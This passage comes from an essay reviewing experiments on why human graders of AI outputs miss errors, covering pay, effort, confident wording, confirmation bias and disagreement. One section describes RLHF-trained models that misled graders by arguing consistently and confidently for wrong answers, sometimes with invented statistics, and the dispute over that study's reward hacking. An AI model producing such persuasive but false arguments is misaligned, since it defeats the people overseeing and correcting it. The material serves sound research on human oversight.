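| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Cards, bar version | 28% | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the improvement on the intuitive-answer questions was statistically significant. Across all five rows, accuracy rose by about 4 points, which could be chance. In the anchoring task, students took 24% longer, but raising the arbitrary number by 10 raised their estimates by about 5 at either level of pay.

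The null results are most convincing for the two abstract questions, where the data are consistent with a rise of at most a few points. For the bar problem and the base-rate problem stated in numbers of people, the experiment may have missed a substantial benefit from high pay.

Enke and colleagues asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with some training in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by a quarter when the bonus rose from $1.30 to $130. Performance on the intuitive-answer questions improved by about that much (from 38% to 48%), but performance on the abstract ones did not improve.

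The difference may come from how easy it is to notice a wrong answer. Anyone who thinks that the ball costs 10 shillings can add up the prices and get 120 instead of 110, but a student who has chosen the wrong card has no similar check. Enke and colleagues conclude that solving such problems takes "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. Within each pay level, students who spent an extra minute on a question were only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. Students also rated their confidence at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 on the card and intuitive-answer questions, although they got most of them wrong, so they had little reason to suspect that they needed another approach.

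These results are a problem for the theory that biases are a sensible way to save effort. Enke and colleagues say the results contradict a model in which people stay close to an anchor because moving further away takes time, since people should then move further when accuracy pays more. A weaker form of the theory could still be true if people don't realize that their estimates are too close to the anchor, because they would then have no reason to spend extra time adjusting them.

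### How far this applies to grading

Checking an answer can be easier than producing one. To check the claim that the ball costs 10 shillings, a grader only has to add two prices. Many errors in AI outputs are also easy to check for, such as a quotation that does not appear in the source or a program that crashes when run. Higher pay could plausibly lead graders to miss fewer of these errors. It should help less when the grader needs an idea that she doesn't have, for instance when a program runs well but solves the wrong problem.

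The students in Nairobi made their own mistakes, but a grader may also read a fluent argument for a wrong answer. The argument can give her a misleading way of looking at the problem before she has found a better one. The Nairobi experiment did not test whether pay helps against such arguments.

The size of the payments matters too. The $1.30 bonus had the buying power of about $23.50 in the United States, yet it did not make students spend longer on the questions. A bonus of a dollar or two for a correct verdict may therefore not make graders work harder. Even with a month's income at stake, just over half of the answers to the intuitive-answer questions were wrong.

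The experiment separates low effort from the other causes of error, but not those causes from each other. A student who fails the card problem may have a bias towards cards that fit the rule, or may never have learned how to test a rule. More pay would not help in either case, but a lesson in logic might help in the second.

### Making objections more work

An experiment can also change how much work each verdict requires. *Bias in the Loop* did this with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI" next to it, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same task.

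The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong. They also randomly varied whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether participants were told about a bonus for accuracy, again with half in each group. They measured performance on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

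Survey researchers had already found that respondents give an answer less often when they learn that it leads to more questions. In *Bias in the Loop*, the participants who had to type in corrections behaved similarly. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false flags. In the 2025 preprint, their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for those who did not have to type anything, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors, such as age and time spent. The version published in *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2026 again reports that the typing requirement led people to make fewer corrections and accept more errors.

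Accuracy could rise despite the extra misses because false flags fell by more. Suppose the share of errors missed rose by 3 percentage points. With four wrong figures and three right ones, the false-flag rate must then have fallen by almost 9 points for accuracy to rise by 2. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, the same changes would have raised accuracy by more than 7 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would think the extra step had improved the graders, even though they were missing more errors.

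Most of the figures participants checked were wrong, so dropping objections at random to save work would have lowered their accuracy. Their accuracy didn't fall, so they must have dropped mainly doubtful objections, many of which were mistaken. The extra work seems to have made them object only when they were more confident (a higher response criterion, in signal detection theory) rather than made them skip tables.

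There are two likely reasons for this. People who were unsure may have accepted the AI's figure because it was less work than correcting it. Others may have looked for the correct figure to type in and found that the AI's was right. The second reason explains the fall in false flags but not why people missed more errors, so at least some participants were probably avoiding the work of copying a number from the table in front of them. The researchers suggest having different people judge and correct the figures, so that flagging an error doesn't create more work for the person who flags it.

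The effect is small, but it is direct evidence that low effort causes misses. Low effort also pushed errors in one direction, because only objections required extra work. Most pay schemes are less informative because they reward or burden the whole job rather than one of the two verdicts.

### Why the bonus proves little

The bonus in *Bias in the Loop* had no meaningful effect on accuracy, misses or false flags, but it was very small. The researchers offered £0.75 to the most accurate 10% of participants, on top of £1.95 for the task. On average, the offer was worth 7.5 pence per person. The ten tables took about nine minutes, so 7.5 pence would pay for about 20 seconds of work at the ordinary rate.

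Participants also could not know whether extra effort would put them in the top 10%. The researchers acknowledge that people may have found the bonus too small or too hard to win. They do not report whether people who heard about it spent longer on the tables, so there is no evidence that it raised effort. It probably did not, since a more generous and more certain bonus did not slow down the students in Nairobi.

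The other experiments on pay for crowd workers have had mixed results. *Bias in the Loop* cites work by Ho and colleagues (2015) as evidence that pay for performance can increase engagement, and work by Shaw and colleagues (2011) and Yin and colleagues (2013) as evidence that it has no effect. Higher fixed pay does not consistently improve labels either. Some variation between tasks is expected, because a bonus can improve labels only where more careful work would change the answer. For example, a bonus may help workers spot typing errors but not help them judge legal arguments.

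### Were the participants already trying hard?

*Bias in the Loop* suggests that participants were already making a considerable effort. Neither the bonus nor the first three figures changed their performance. They often spent longer on each table than the researchers had expected, and some sent messages saying they were interested in the work. Accuracy also varied greatly between tables, which would not happen if people were giving the same answer every time.

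Most of this evidence is weak. The bonus was so small that we can learn little about effort from its failure. The first three figures may have made no difference because participants judged each table on its merits, as the researchers suggest. But participants may also have already made up their minds about AI, or never noticed that those figures were wrong. The differences between tables show that participants didn't all click without looking, but a minority may still have been careless.

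Participants caught some kinds of errors much more often than others. They caught 82% of errors in which a figure was written incorrectly, for example with two digits confused, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, although the rules were on the screen.

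A misspelled figure is easy to catch by comparing it with the table, so the 18% who missed it probably include some who did not look carefully. This share also gives a rough limit on how much carelessness can explain. In the table that required the rules, only 31 out of 100 people caught the error. If 18% of people accepted the figure for each table without looking, carelessness would account for 18 of the 69 misses, or about a quarter. The other 51 people would have looked and still accepted a wrong figure.

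Lack of knowledge can also cause false flags. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this required understanding two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants accepted the figure. If this table and the one that required the rules were both among the seven that counted, they accounted for nearly two-thirds of all wrong verdicts, and participants were right about 83% of the time on the other five. A larger bonus could hardly have made up for the missing knowledge.

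The researchers are partly right, because many participants examined the tables and still reached the wrong conclusion, and more effort of the same kind would not have helped them much. But some people missed errors that needed only a quick comparison, and having to type one number made participants object less often. Both findings suggest that not everyone was doing their best.

### Time spent and attitudes to AI

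The evidence on time spent is less clear. *Bias in the Loop* found almost no correlation between the total time a person took and their accuracy. Participants spent an average of 55 seconds both on tables they judged correctly and on tables they got wrong. However, when the researchers divided people into four groups by time and controlled for age, attitudes and other factors, the slower groups were more accurate. They missed fewer errors but raised more false flags. Beck's dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), which includes an earlier version of the experiment, reports the same pattern.

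The two results may be compatible. A few people who left the page open while doing something else could hide a relationship in a simple correlation, but they would matter less after the researchers grouped people into quarters. The results still don't show that extra time made anyone more accurate, because people chose how long to spend, and those who took longer may have been more conscientious or suspicious to begin with.

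About 1,230 of the participants in this experiment had answered a survey about AI a week earlier. Those with less favourable views of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors, although they also flagged more errors that weren't there. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those with more favourable views, so an ordinary crowd of graders may be fairly trusting of AI.

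Part of the sceptics' advantage may come from a lower response criterion, meaning a greater readiness to call a figure wrong, rather than from a better ability to spot errors. Four of the seven figures were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time, and someone who accepted everything only 43%. Objecting more often therefore tended to improve accuracy, even for a person who could not tell right figures from wrong ones. If only one figure in twenty had been wrong, the sceptics' false flags would have lowered their accuracy much more.

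The experiment also had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it can't show whether people missed errors because they trusted the AI or because they found the tables difficult.

### When a bonus for accuracy discourages checking

Errors were common in both experiments, but a good model makes few of them, and this changes what a bonus for accuracy rewards. Let $q$ be the share of outputs that are wrong. A grader who accepts everything is right about $1-q$ of them. If she checks instead, and flags a share $H$ of wrong outputs and a share $F$ of right ones, her accuracy changes by

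$$qH - (1-q)F.$$

The attentive grader from the earlier examples flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If 30% of outputs are wrong, checking raises her accuracy to 87%, from the 70% she would get by approving everything. If 5% are wrong, checking lowers it from 95% to 89.5%, because her false flags outnumber the errors she catches. Checking improves her accuracy only when more than one output in nine is wrong. Below that rate, paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to approve everything without checking.

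A grader who never flags correct outputs has less reason to check as the model improves. Suppose checking an output costs her $1 worth of time and catches 80% of errors. To make checking worthwhile, the bonus for each correct verdict must be at least $12.50 if 10% of outputs are wrong, and $125 if 1% are. The necessary bonus grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

A pay experiment with a reliable model could therefore fail to improve error detection even if all the graders could find the errors and cared only about money. The researcher might conclude that the graders were biased, when they had decided that checking earned too little to be worth the effort. Rewarding graders for catching seeded errors avoids this problem, because the developer decides how many errors to plant, however reliable the model is.

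### Cutting time and adding work

Researchers can control time more directly than effort by setting a limit. According to *Bias in the Loop*, Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. This seems to conflict with the anchoring result from Nairobi, where students spent 24% longer but were no less influenced by the anchor.

Extra time may help people a lot when they have too little to finish their usual reasoning, and much less once they have enough, which would reconcile the findings. The Nairobi students had up to 100 minutes for an experiment meant to last about an hour, and none of them used it all. Students with the larger bonus probably spent their extra minute going over the same reasoning. By contrast, more time would let a grader who has three minutes for a text that takes fifteen to read see evidence she has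 not yet read.

Long jobs may change people's judgements in other ways. In one study in Beck's dissertation, people judged whether online posts were hateful or offensive, and they became slightly less likely to use either label as they went on. They may have grown tired, or become used to unpleasant language and judged later posts by a different standard. It is hard to tell which from the labels alone, particularly as people can reasonably disagree about what is offensive. In another study in the dissertation, the labels differed depending on whether the questions about a post appeared on one screen or two.

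The emissions experiment was too short to show much about tiredness. The researchers expect that typing in a correction may feel like more of a burden later in a long task, which would lead people to miss more errors. A grader who checks hundreds of outputs a day could be affected more than someone who checks ten tables.

Changing graders' pay or time can show how many misses depend on effort, but it can't by itself separate bias from lack of knowledge. A researcher could plant some plain errors and some backed by a confident explanation, pay some graders much more than others for each error they catch, and record whether graders opened the source or ran the code. If the better-paid graders checked more and caught the errors backed by an explanation, the misses at lower pay came from low effort. If they checked more and still accepted those errors, the researcher could teach half of them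 the relevant rule. Taught graders who had lacked only knowledge should then catch the errors, while those who still favoured the confident explanation would probably have a bias.

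## Experiments that change what the grader sees

Researchers can also keep pay and time constant and vary the outputs. Suppose two groups of graders judge the same wrong answer, but one group reads a clumsy argument for it and the other reads a polished one. Graders who accept a fixed share of outputs without reading them will miss the error equally often in both groups. If the group with the polished argument misses it more often, the difference between the arguments caused the extra misses.

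Graders would also miss fewer errors in the clumsy outputs if they read only those closely, so researchers try to measure how hard graders work on each version. If graders put in equal effort and still miss more errors in one version, laziness doesn't explain the difference. They may still have lacked time or knowledge, since a grader who can check an answer herself has little need to rely on the output's argument.

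### The same wrong answer with a better argument

Wen and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind, comparing the outputs of two small language models before and after RLHF. They used Llama-2-7B to answer questions about stories and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs. They trained two versions of the story model, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about similar stories, and the other from votes on ChatbotArena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests available for its problem.

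Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, graded the answers about stories in three minutes each, and ten students graded the programs in ten minutes each. Both groups earned more for right verdicts, and the students' pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident wrong verdict to $9 for a fully confident right one. Graders didn't know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

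| Task and source of the reward | Misses before RLHF | Misses after | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, ChatbotArena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The figures for missed errors cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each story question had two possible answers, so the model defended the same wrong answer both times, and only its arguments changed. With the trained model's arguments, graders accepted about 24 more of every hundred wrong answers, and they were more often fully confident in a wrong answer.

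Over 70% of the freelancers and 90% of the students made more errors on the trained model's outputs than on the earlier ones, so the rise did not come from a few gullible people.

The 58.5% in the first row is worse than a coin toss, which a lack of knowledge alone would not explain. Something in the outputs seems to have led graders towards the wrong verdict. The sample was only 250 questions, so a few of the percentage points above 50% could be due to chance, and with the ChatbotArena reward the graders did about as well as a coin toss.

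### Did the graders try equally hard?

The students seem to have worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs. They spent 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 on the earlier version's, and wrote slightly more tests with more variety. This makes it unlikely that they missed more errors because they had stopped trying.

The evidence on effort is weaker for the stories. The freelancers used all three minutes with both versions, but the time limit would have hidden any difference in how long they wanted to spend on each.

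Even with equal time, graders may check a program less thoroughly if it takes longer to check. The trained model wrote more tangled programs, with fewer of the small named functions that help a reader follow the logic, so a student might have needed much longer to find a mistake in one. The students ran tests instead. In a pilot study, they had written an average of 2.4 tests per program, all with simple inputs, and the training had rewarded programs for passing this sort of test. One wrong program passed all four of its grader's tests, and the grader was certain that it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests.

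The student graders all tended to take the same shortcut of testing the programs with simple inputs, so five of them would probably have missed the same mistakes as one. But a single test with a very large number might have revealed the mistakes in some of these programs, so more time or better advice on testing could have helped.

RLHF changed the story arguments differently, by making them more consistent. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and graders noticed. Afterwards it argued for one answer throughout, whether or not that answer was right. Graders had been using inconsistency as a sign of error. That was sensible while wrong answers tended to come with muddled arguments, but it stopped working once the model argued consistently for wrong answers too.

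The trained model also supported wrong answers with more convincing evidence, some of it invented. In one case it defended an answer about open-access publishing with invented economic figures, and the grader wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". A grader can catch an invented figure by looking for it in the text, but a real quotation taken out of context is harder, because the grader will find it where the model said it was and may take that as confirmation.

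### Would ordinary training produce such arguments?

Wen and colleagues presented their training as standard practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*).

During training, the model read only about the first tenth of a typical story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o, a more capable model, check these excerpts, and it judged between 86% and 89% of them insufficient to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it couldn't check which answer was right. The model being trained could do little to earn more reward except sound more convincing.

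Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the ChatbotArena reward, but gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model (Llama 3.1) and had it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. They did not repeat the experiment with human graders or rerun the other two set-ups.

They also cut the stories again while keeping their other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but they report that "reward hacking" had already disappeared, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. This definition is narrow, because a model that earns more reward without becoming more accurate may still be learning to persuade. Testing that would require human graders.

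In the programming task, the training cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect on programs.

In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues defend their deliberate choice to hide the story from the reward model. They argue that this imitates a realistic judge, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They add that they never rewarded the model for deceiving people, and that many companies have to shorten texts during training. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention these choices. An appendix does list the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them, but the main text doesn't discuss the omission and describes the training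 as "standard, innocuous practices".

The critics are right that the experiment is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, because a developer who wanted correct answers would let the model read the story. Wen and colleagues' own control test also supports their view, since misses rose far less when the models were rewarded for correct outputs instead.

The critique matters less for the question of why graders miss errors. The graders had access to the whole story, even though the reward model did not, and they accepted the same wrong answers more often when the arguments were better. That finding holds however the model learned to write those arguments. The three-minute limit does narrow the finding, because nobody could read a whole story in that time. The experiment shows that a better argument misleads people who can't check it fully, but it doesn't show that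 the argument would mislead someone who had an hour.

### Confident wording

The trained model's arguments differed from the earlier ones in several ways, including their evidence, consistency and style. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tried to isolate style. They had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. For some outputs, they added hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, or in simple or complex language. The other outputs had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked the errors in 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked about 300 of those outputs for comparison.

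| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more factual errors and the crowd workers found fewer. Even if every error the workers marked was real, they could have caught only about 9% of the errors in assertive outputs, compared with up to 57% in cautious ones.

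The instructions changed more than the tone, however. Cautious outputs were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Rewriting the same claims in two tones would have been a stricter test. The researchers also checked only 50 to 60 outputs in each style. Going by the percentages, they found factual errors in six cautious outputs and 14 assertive ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But the crowd workers graded several times as many outputs, and they marked factual errors three times as often in cautious outputs as in assertive ones. Unless the cautious outputs contained far more errors, which the researchers' checks give no reason to believe, tone affected the workers' verdicts.

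Tone may have mattered because the workers had little time to check facts. The instructions asked them to look up claims on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60 pence for a pair of outputs, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to look for seven kinds of error in each output and rate its quality, so few can have looked up many claims. Judging an output by how confident it sounds is quicker than looking up its claims, and workers with more time or a stronger incentive might have relied on tone less.

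Still, the workers were paying attention. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a different question, and the workers rated it lower than the other answer over 97% of the time. They correctly marked such answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than other answers, even though answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers formed an overall impression first and let it influence each specific judgement. A confident tone could similarly create a good impression that hides errors.

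Lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the misses either, because crowd workers also missed repetition, which takes careful reading but no outside knowledge to spot. They marked 1.2% of assertive outputs as repetitive, while the researchers marked 10.5%. Without a style instruction, crowd workers marked 3.2% and the researchers 5.1%. However, the researchers' figures rest on only about six repetitive outputs in the assertive style and three without an instruction.

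Complex language made little difference to how often the workers marked factual errors (4.4% for complex outputs and 5.1% for simple ones). Long words and technical terms apparently did less than a confident tone to make claims seem true.

Hosking and colleagues also compared two ways of asking for an overall quality score. Some workers gave only the score, and their scores fell much more when the output was a refusal than when it contained a factual error. Other workers first went through the list of possible errors, and their scores more closely matched the errors they had marked. The list may have reminded them to care about accuracy, or they may have wanted their score to agree with the errors they had just reported.

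Overall scores correlated strongly with ratings of assertiveness (0.68). People may like confident outputs, or good outputs may seem more confident to them. If people do reward confidence for its own sake, RLHF will teach models to sound confident.

### Researching an answer after the AI has given one

Graders usually see an AI's answer before they check it, and the answer may affect what they look for. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tracked people's confidence through this process. They recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions that most people would need expert help with, covering contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language.

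For each question, participants first gave the probability that each answer was right. They then read an answer by GPT-4, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their probabilities. After that, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes without AI and gave a final judgement. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75%).

Half of the participants also received guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. They got 73% of the study's questions right, compared with 74% for those without guidance, and the difference could easily be chance. Anyone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without doing any research would have scored 75%.

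Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Low effort is an unlikely explanation, because each participant spent 20 minutes on each of 48 questions, or 16 hours in total. Graders in most jobs spend far less time on each output.

The guidance may even have done some harm. Among the first 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without it, though this didn't happen among the remaining 39. Across the whole experiment, people with guidance moved as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as people without it, but less far towards its right ones.

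### Was it confirmation bias?

Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias, but some trust in GPT-4 was reasonable. If an adviser is right 75% of the time, a person who knows nothing else about a question should put the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of the adviser's answer. She'll then accept most of its wrong answers, but only because she can't tell which ones are wrong. She would get fewer questions right if she ignored the adviser.

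This explains why participants were confident before their research but not why they became more confident afterwards. Bayes' rule describes how findings should change the odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{findings} \mid \text{adviser right})}{P(\text{findings} \mid \text{adviser wrong})}.$$

A single search can turn up misleading evidence, but when the adviser is wrong, a person's findings should on average lower her log odds that the adviser is right, or leave them unchanged. This holds if she correctly judges how likely those findings would be if the adviser were right and if the adviser were wrong. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds, and on average it rose. There were only 12 wrong answers, so the web may happen to be misleading on those questions. Otherwise, participants must have misinterpreted their findings.

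A participant who expects GPT-4 to be right may show confirmation bias, noticing a page that supports one of its claims and passing over a page that contradicts another. But she could also weigh every page fairly and still become too confident because she overestimates how good her search was.

Suppose a grader without legal training is 75% confident that GPT-4's answer is right, then looks for a contradiction and finds none. She believes she would find one 60% of the time if the answer were wrong, and never if it were right. The odds that the answer is right should then rise from 3 to 1 to 7.5 to 1, so she becomes 88% confident. If someone without legal training would actually find the contradiction only 10% of the time, the odds should be 3.3 to 1, or 77%. She reasoned correctly but overestimated her ability to find contradictions.

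Participants' explanations fit this account quite well. Many became more confident when their research turned up nothing that specifically contradicted GPT-4. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another found a legal question too hard to understand and leaned towards GPT-4's answer, reasoning that AI is usually right, which was a fairly sensible way to handle a gap in knowledge.

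The quality of the guidance also suggests that a lack of knowledge was a problem. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong. On average, they thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer, rising to 55% for those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Participants had no good way to tell which suggestions were useful, and many of the suggestions would have taken a long time to follow up.

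Participants also resisted wrong answers somewhat better than simple confirmation bias would predict. By the end of their research, their odds on GPT-4's answer had grown by a factor about half as large when that answer was wrong as when it was right. They had found some evidence of its errors, but not enough to outweigh their trust in it.

The experiment can't show how much of the rise was due to confirmation bias, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A direct test would have half the participants do the research before seeing the answer. If they found more of the contrary evidence than the other half, seeing the answer early must have distorted the search. If they didn't, they probably lacked the knowledge to recognise it.

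### Reading the case for both answers

People may think more critically about an answer if they also read an argument against it. A longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that tested this. In it, 192 people each answered four questions on similar topics and could chat with GPT-3.5 for help. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers.

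GPT-3.5 correctly answered 75% of the questions when asked directly. People who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time after the chat, and those who had not were right 69% of the time. The planned comparison found no reliable difference in accuracy between the two groups.

Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow GPT-3.5. After the chat, the odds they gave its answer were about three times as high as before, on average, compared with about five times in the other group. If a source is right 75% of the time, someone who starts out undecided should roughly triple the odds she gives its answer, so the first group moved about the right amount and the second moved too far.

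The group that had read both arguments also did better on the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis. But the group's Brier score, which measures how far stated probabilities are from the truth, was slightly worse than that of people who had not read the arguments. The researchers also found no sign that the arguments helped people distinguish GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones. The arguments probably made people more sceptical of the chatbot in general, which in signal detection theory means that they changed the response criterion more than the sensitivity.

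Some participants did find errors. Each person had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered theirs correctly. In 20 of these cases, the chatbot gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. A person can notice a contradiction without knowing any law or surgery, so even non-experts have some way to catch errors.

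The researchers also told half of the participants about a possible £6 bonus, which had no significant effect. The bonus was hard to win, because it depended on whether an AI system did much better after imitating the participant's questions, and nobody earned it.

### When trusting the AI looks like good judgement

An earlier result was more hopeful. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model did better on difficult questions than either did alone. They suggested that this was partly because people cross-examined the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for some of the improvement: people answered a question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise went along with the model.

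A person who answers the questions she knows and accepts the model's answers on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without checking any of the model's answers. Suppose she knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions with four options each. If she guesses the rest, she'll get 47.5% right. Suppose the model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she accepts its answers instead of guessing, she'll get 72% right.

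Her score makes her look like a good judge of the model, but she misses 70% of its errors because she accepts every error on questions whose answers she doesn't know. If the model's accuracy improves to 95%, her score rises to 96.5%, but she still misses 70% of its errors. If the questions become so hard that she knows none of the answers, she misses every error.

The conversations about factual questions fit this explanation. When people got the answer right, they had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 when they got it wrong. They did best when they sent no messages. Bowman and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

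But people probably sent more messages when a question was hard. If so, longer conversations would have ended in more wrong answers even if every message helped. To find out whether cross-examination works, researchers would have to randomly assign how many messages each person could send.

Bowman and colleagues also used questions about long stories. For these questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy. People had five minutes and could not read the whole story, so they rarely knew the answer beforehand. Any advantage they had over the model alone must have come from something other than prior knowledge, perhaps from checking the model's claims against parts of the story.

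## Evidence from everyday grading: votes, timings and raters' accounts

Most grading takes place outside experiments, so nobody varies the pay or rewrites the outputs to see how the grades change. Developers still know how long each grade took and how often graders contradict themselves or one another, and some graders have described their work to journalists and researchers. This evidence can suggest that graders were careless, but every suspicious pattern in it has other possible explanations.

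### Speed, repetition and attention checks

A very fast verdict is the clearest sign of low effort. Reading 400 words takes most people over a minute, so a grader who accepts an output of that length after ten seconds has almost certainly not read it all. Rejecting it after ten seconds is less suspicious, because one serious error is enough to reject an output and an expert may spot it in the first line. She can't properly accept the output until she has checked all of it.

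Slow verdicts are harder to interpret. The grader may have been careful, confused or away from her desk. In the emissions experiment, the time people took hardly correlated with their accuracy. A minimum grading time also stops working once graders learn about it, since they can open an output and wait.

A long run of identical answers suggests that a grader is clicking without looking, but the strength of this evidence depends on the task. The attentive grader from the earlier examples flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If one output in ten is wrong, she accepts 83% of all outputs. Over 500 outputs, she should produce about two runs of twenty or more acceptances, even though she reads everything. Such runs are much stronger evidence when graders choose between two outputs in shuffled positions. Fewer than one careful grader in 4,000 would pick the left-hand output twenty times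 in a row at some point in 500 pairs.

Attention checks are items that anyone who reads them should get right, such as an absurd answer or an instruction to choose a particular option. Failing one suggests the grader wasn't reading, though she may instead have misunderstood the instruction or taken the absurd answer for a display fault. A single check is weak evidence. If a careless grader skips 40% of items and fails every check she skips, she still passes a single check 60% of the time, and would pass all three if given three 22% of the time. But a careful grader who overlooks one item in twenty would fail at least one of the three about 14% of the time.

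A grader can pass the checks and still be biased. The crowd workers Hosking and colleagues studied almost always marked down answers to the wrong question, but they missed most factual errors in assertive outputs.

### Grading the same output twice

Developers can also test whether a grader agrees with herself by showing her an output she has already judged. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a mathematical study of how to monitor and pay people who compare AI outputs, calls this "self-consistency monitoring" and considers basing pay on how often the judgments match. The method needs no answer key and doesn't penalise graders for unusual tastes, as long as those tastes stay the same.

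Carelessness lowers a grader's agreement with herself if her careless answers are random. Suppose two graders judge each pair of outputs twice. The careful one always prefers the same output in a pair, and the careless one does too, except that she picks at random 40% of the time. The careless grader reads a pair both times in only 36% of cases. In the other 64% she agrees with herself half the time, so her overall agreement is 68%. But a grader who accepts everything unread agrees with herself every time, and so does one who is always swayed by a confident tone.

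Careful people also change their minds. For *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), five people each rated 60 ambiguous pictures a second time. Their new ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with their earlier ones, compared with 0.67 between different people. If we read these figures as shares of the variation in ratings, about 12% came from lasting differences between people and 21% from individuals' own inconsistency, so inconsistency would account for nearly two-thirds of the apparent disagreement between people. Judging pictures is a different task from checking AI outputs, but when two graders disagree about an output, each might also grade it differently a second time.

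Asking people to review their reasons reveals more than asking them for a verdict again. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each answer. They later judged whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. Annotators found errors of their own on 188 of the 500 items, and their peers rejected answers on 258. Each item had nearly four explanations on average, so annotators probably took back a much smaller share of individual answers than the share of items suggests.

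*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these reviews to define an individual error as an answer whose explanation the annotator herself later rejects. This separates a slip from a stable difference of opinion, but it can't detect a mistake that the annotator still believes. Reviewers rejected 153 "neither" answers in *VariErr NLI*, and only the annotators' peers rejected 92 of them. Some of these may be mistakes the annotators didn't recognize, and others may be reasonable answers that their peers disagreed with.

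### When graders disagree

Careful graders can disagree a great deal, so disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that one of them was careless. For *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) recruited four computer science students who were keen to do the job well. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification. They rated answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, on qualities including reasoning and organisation. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is complete agreement.

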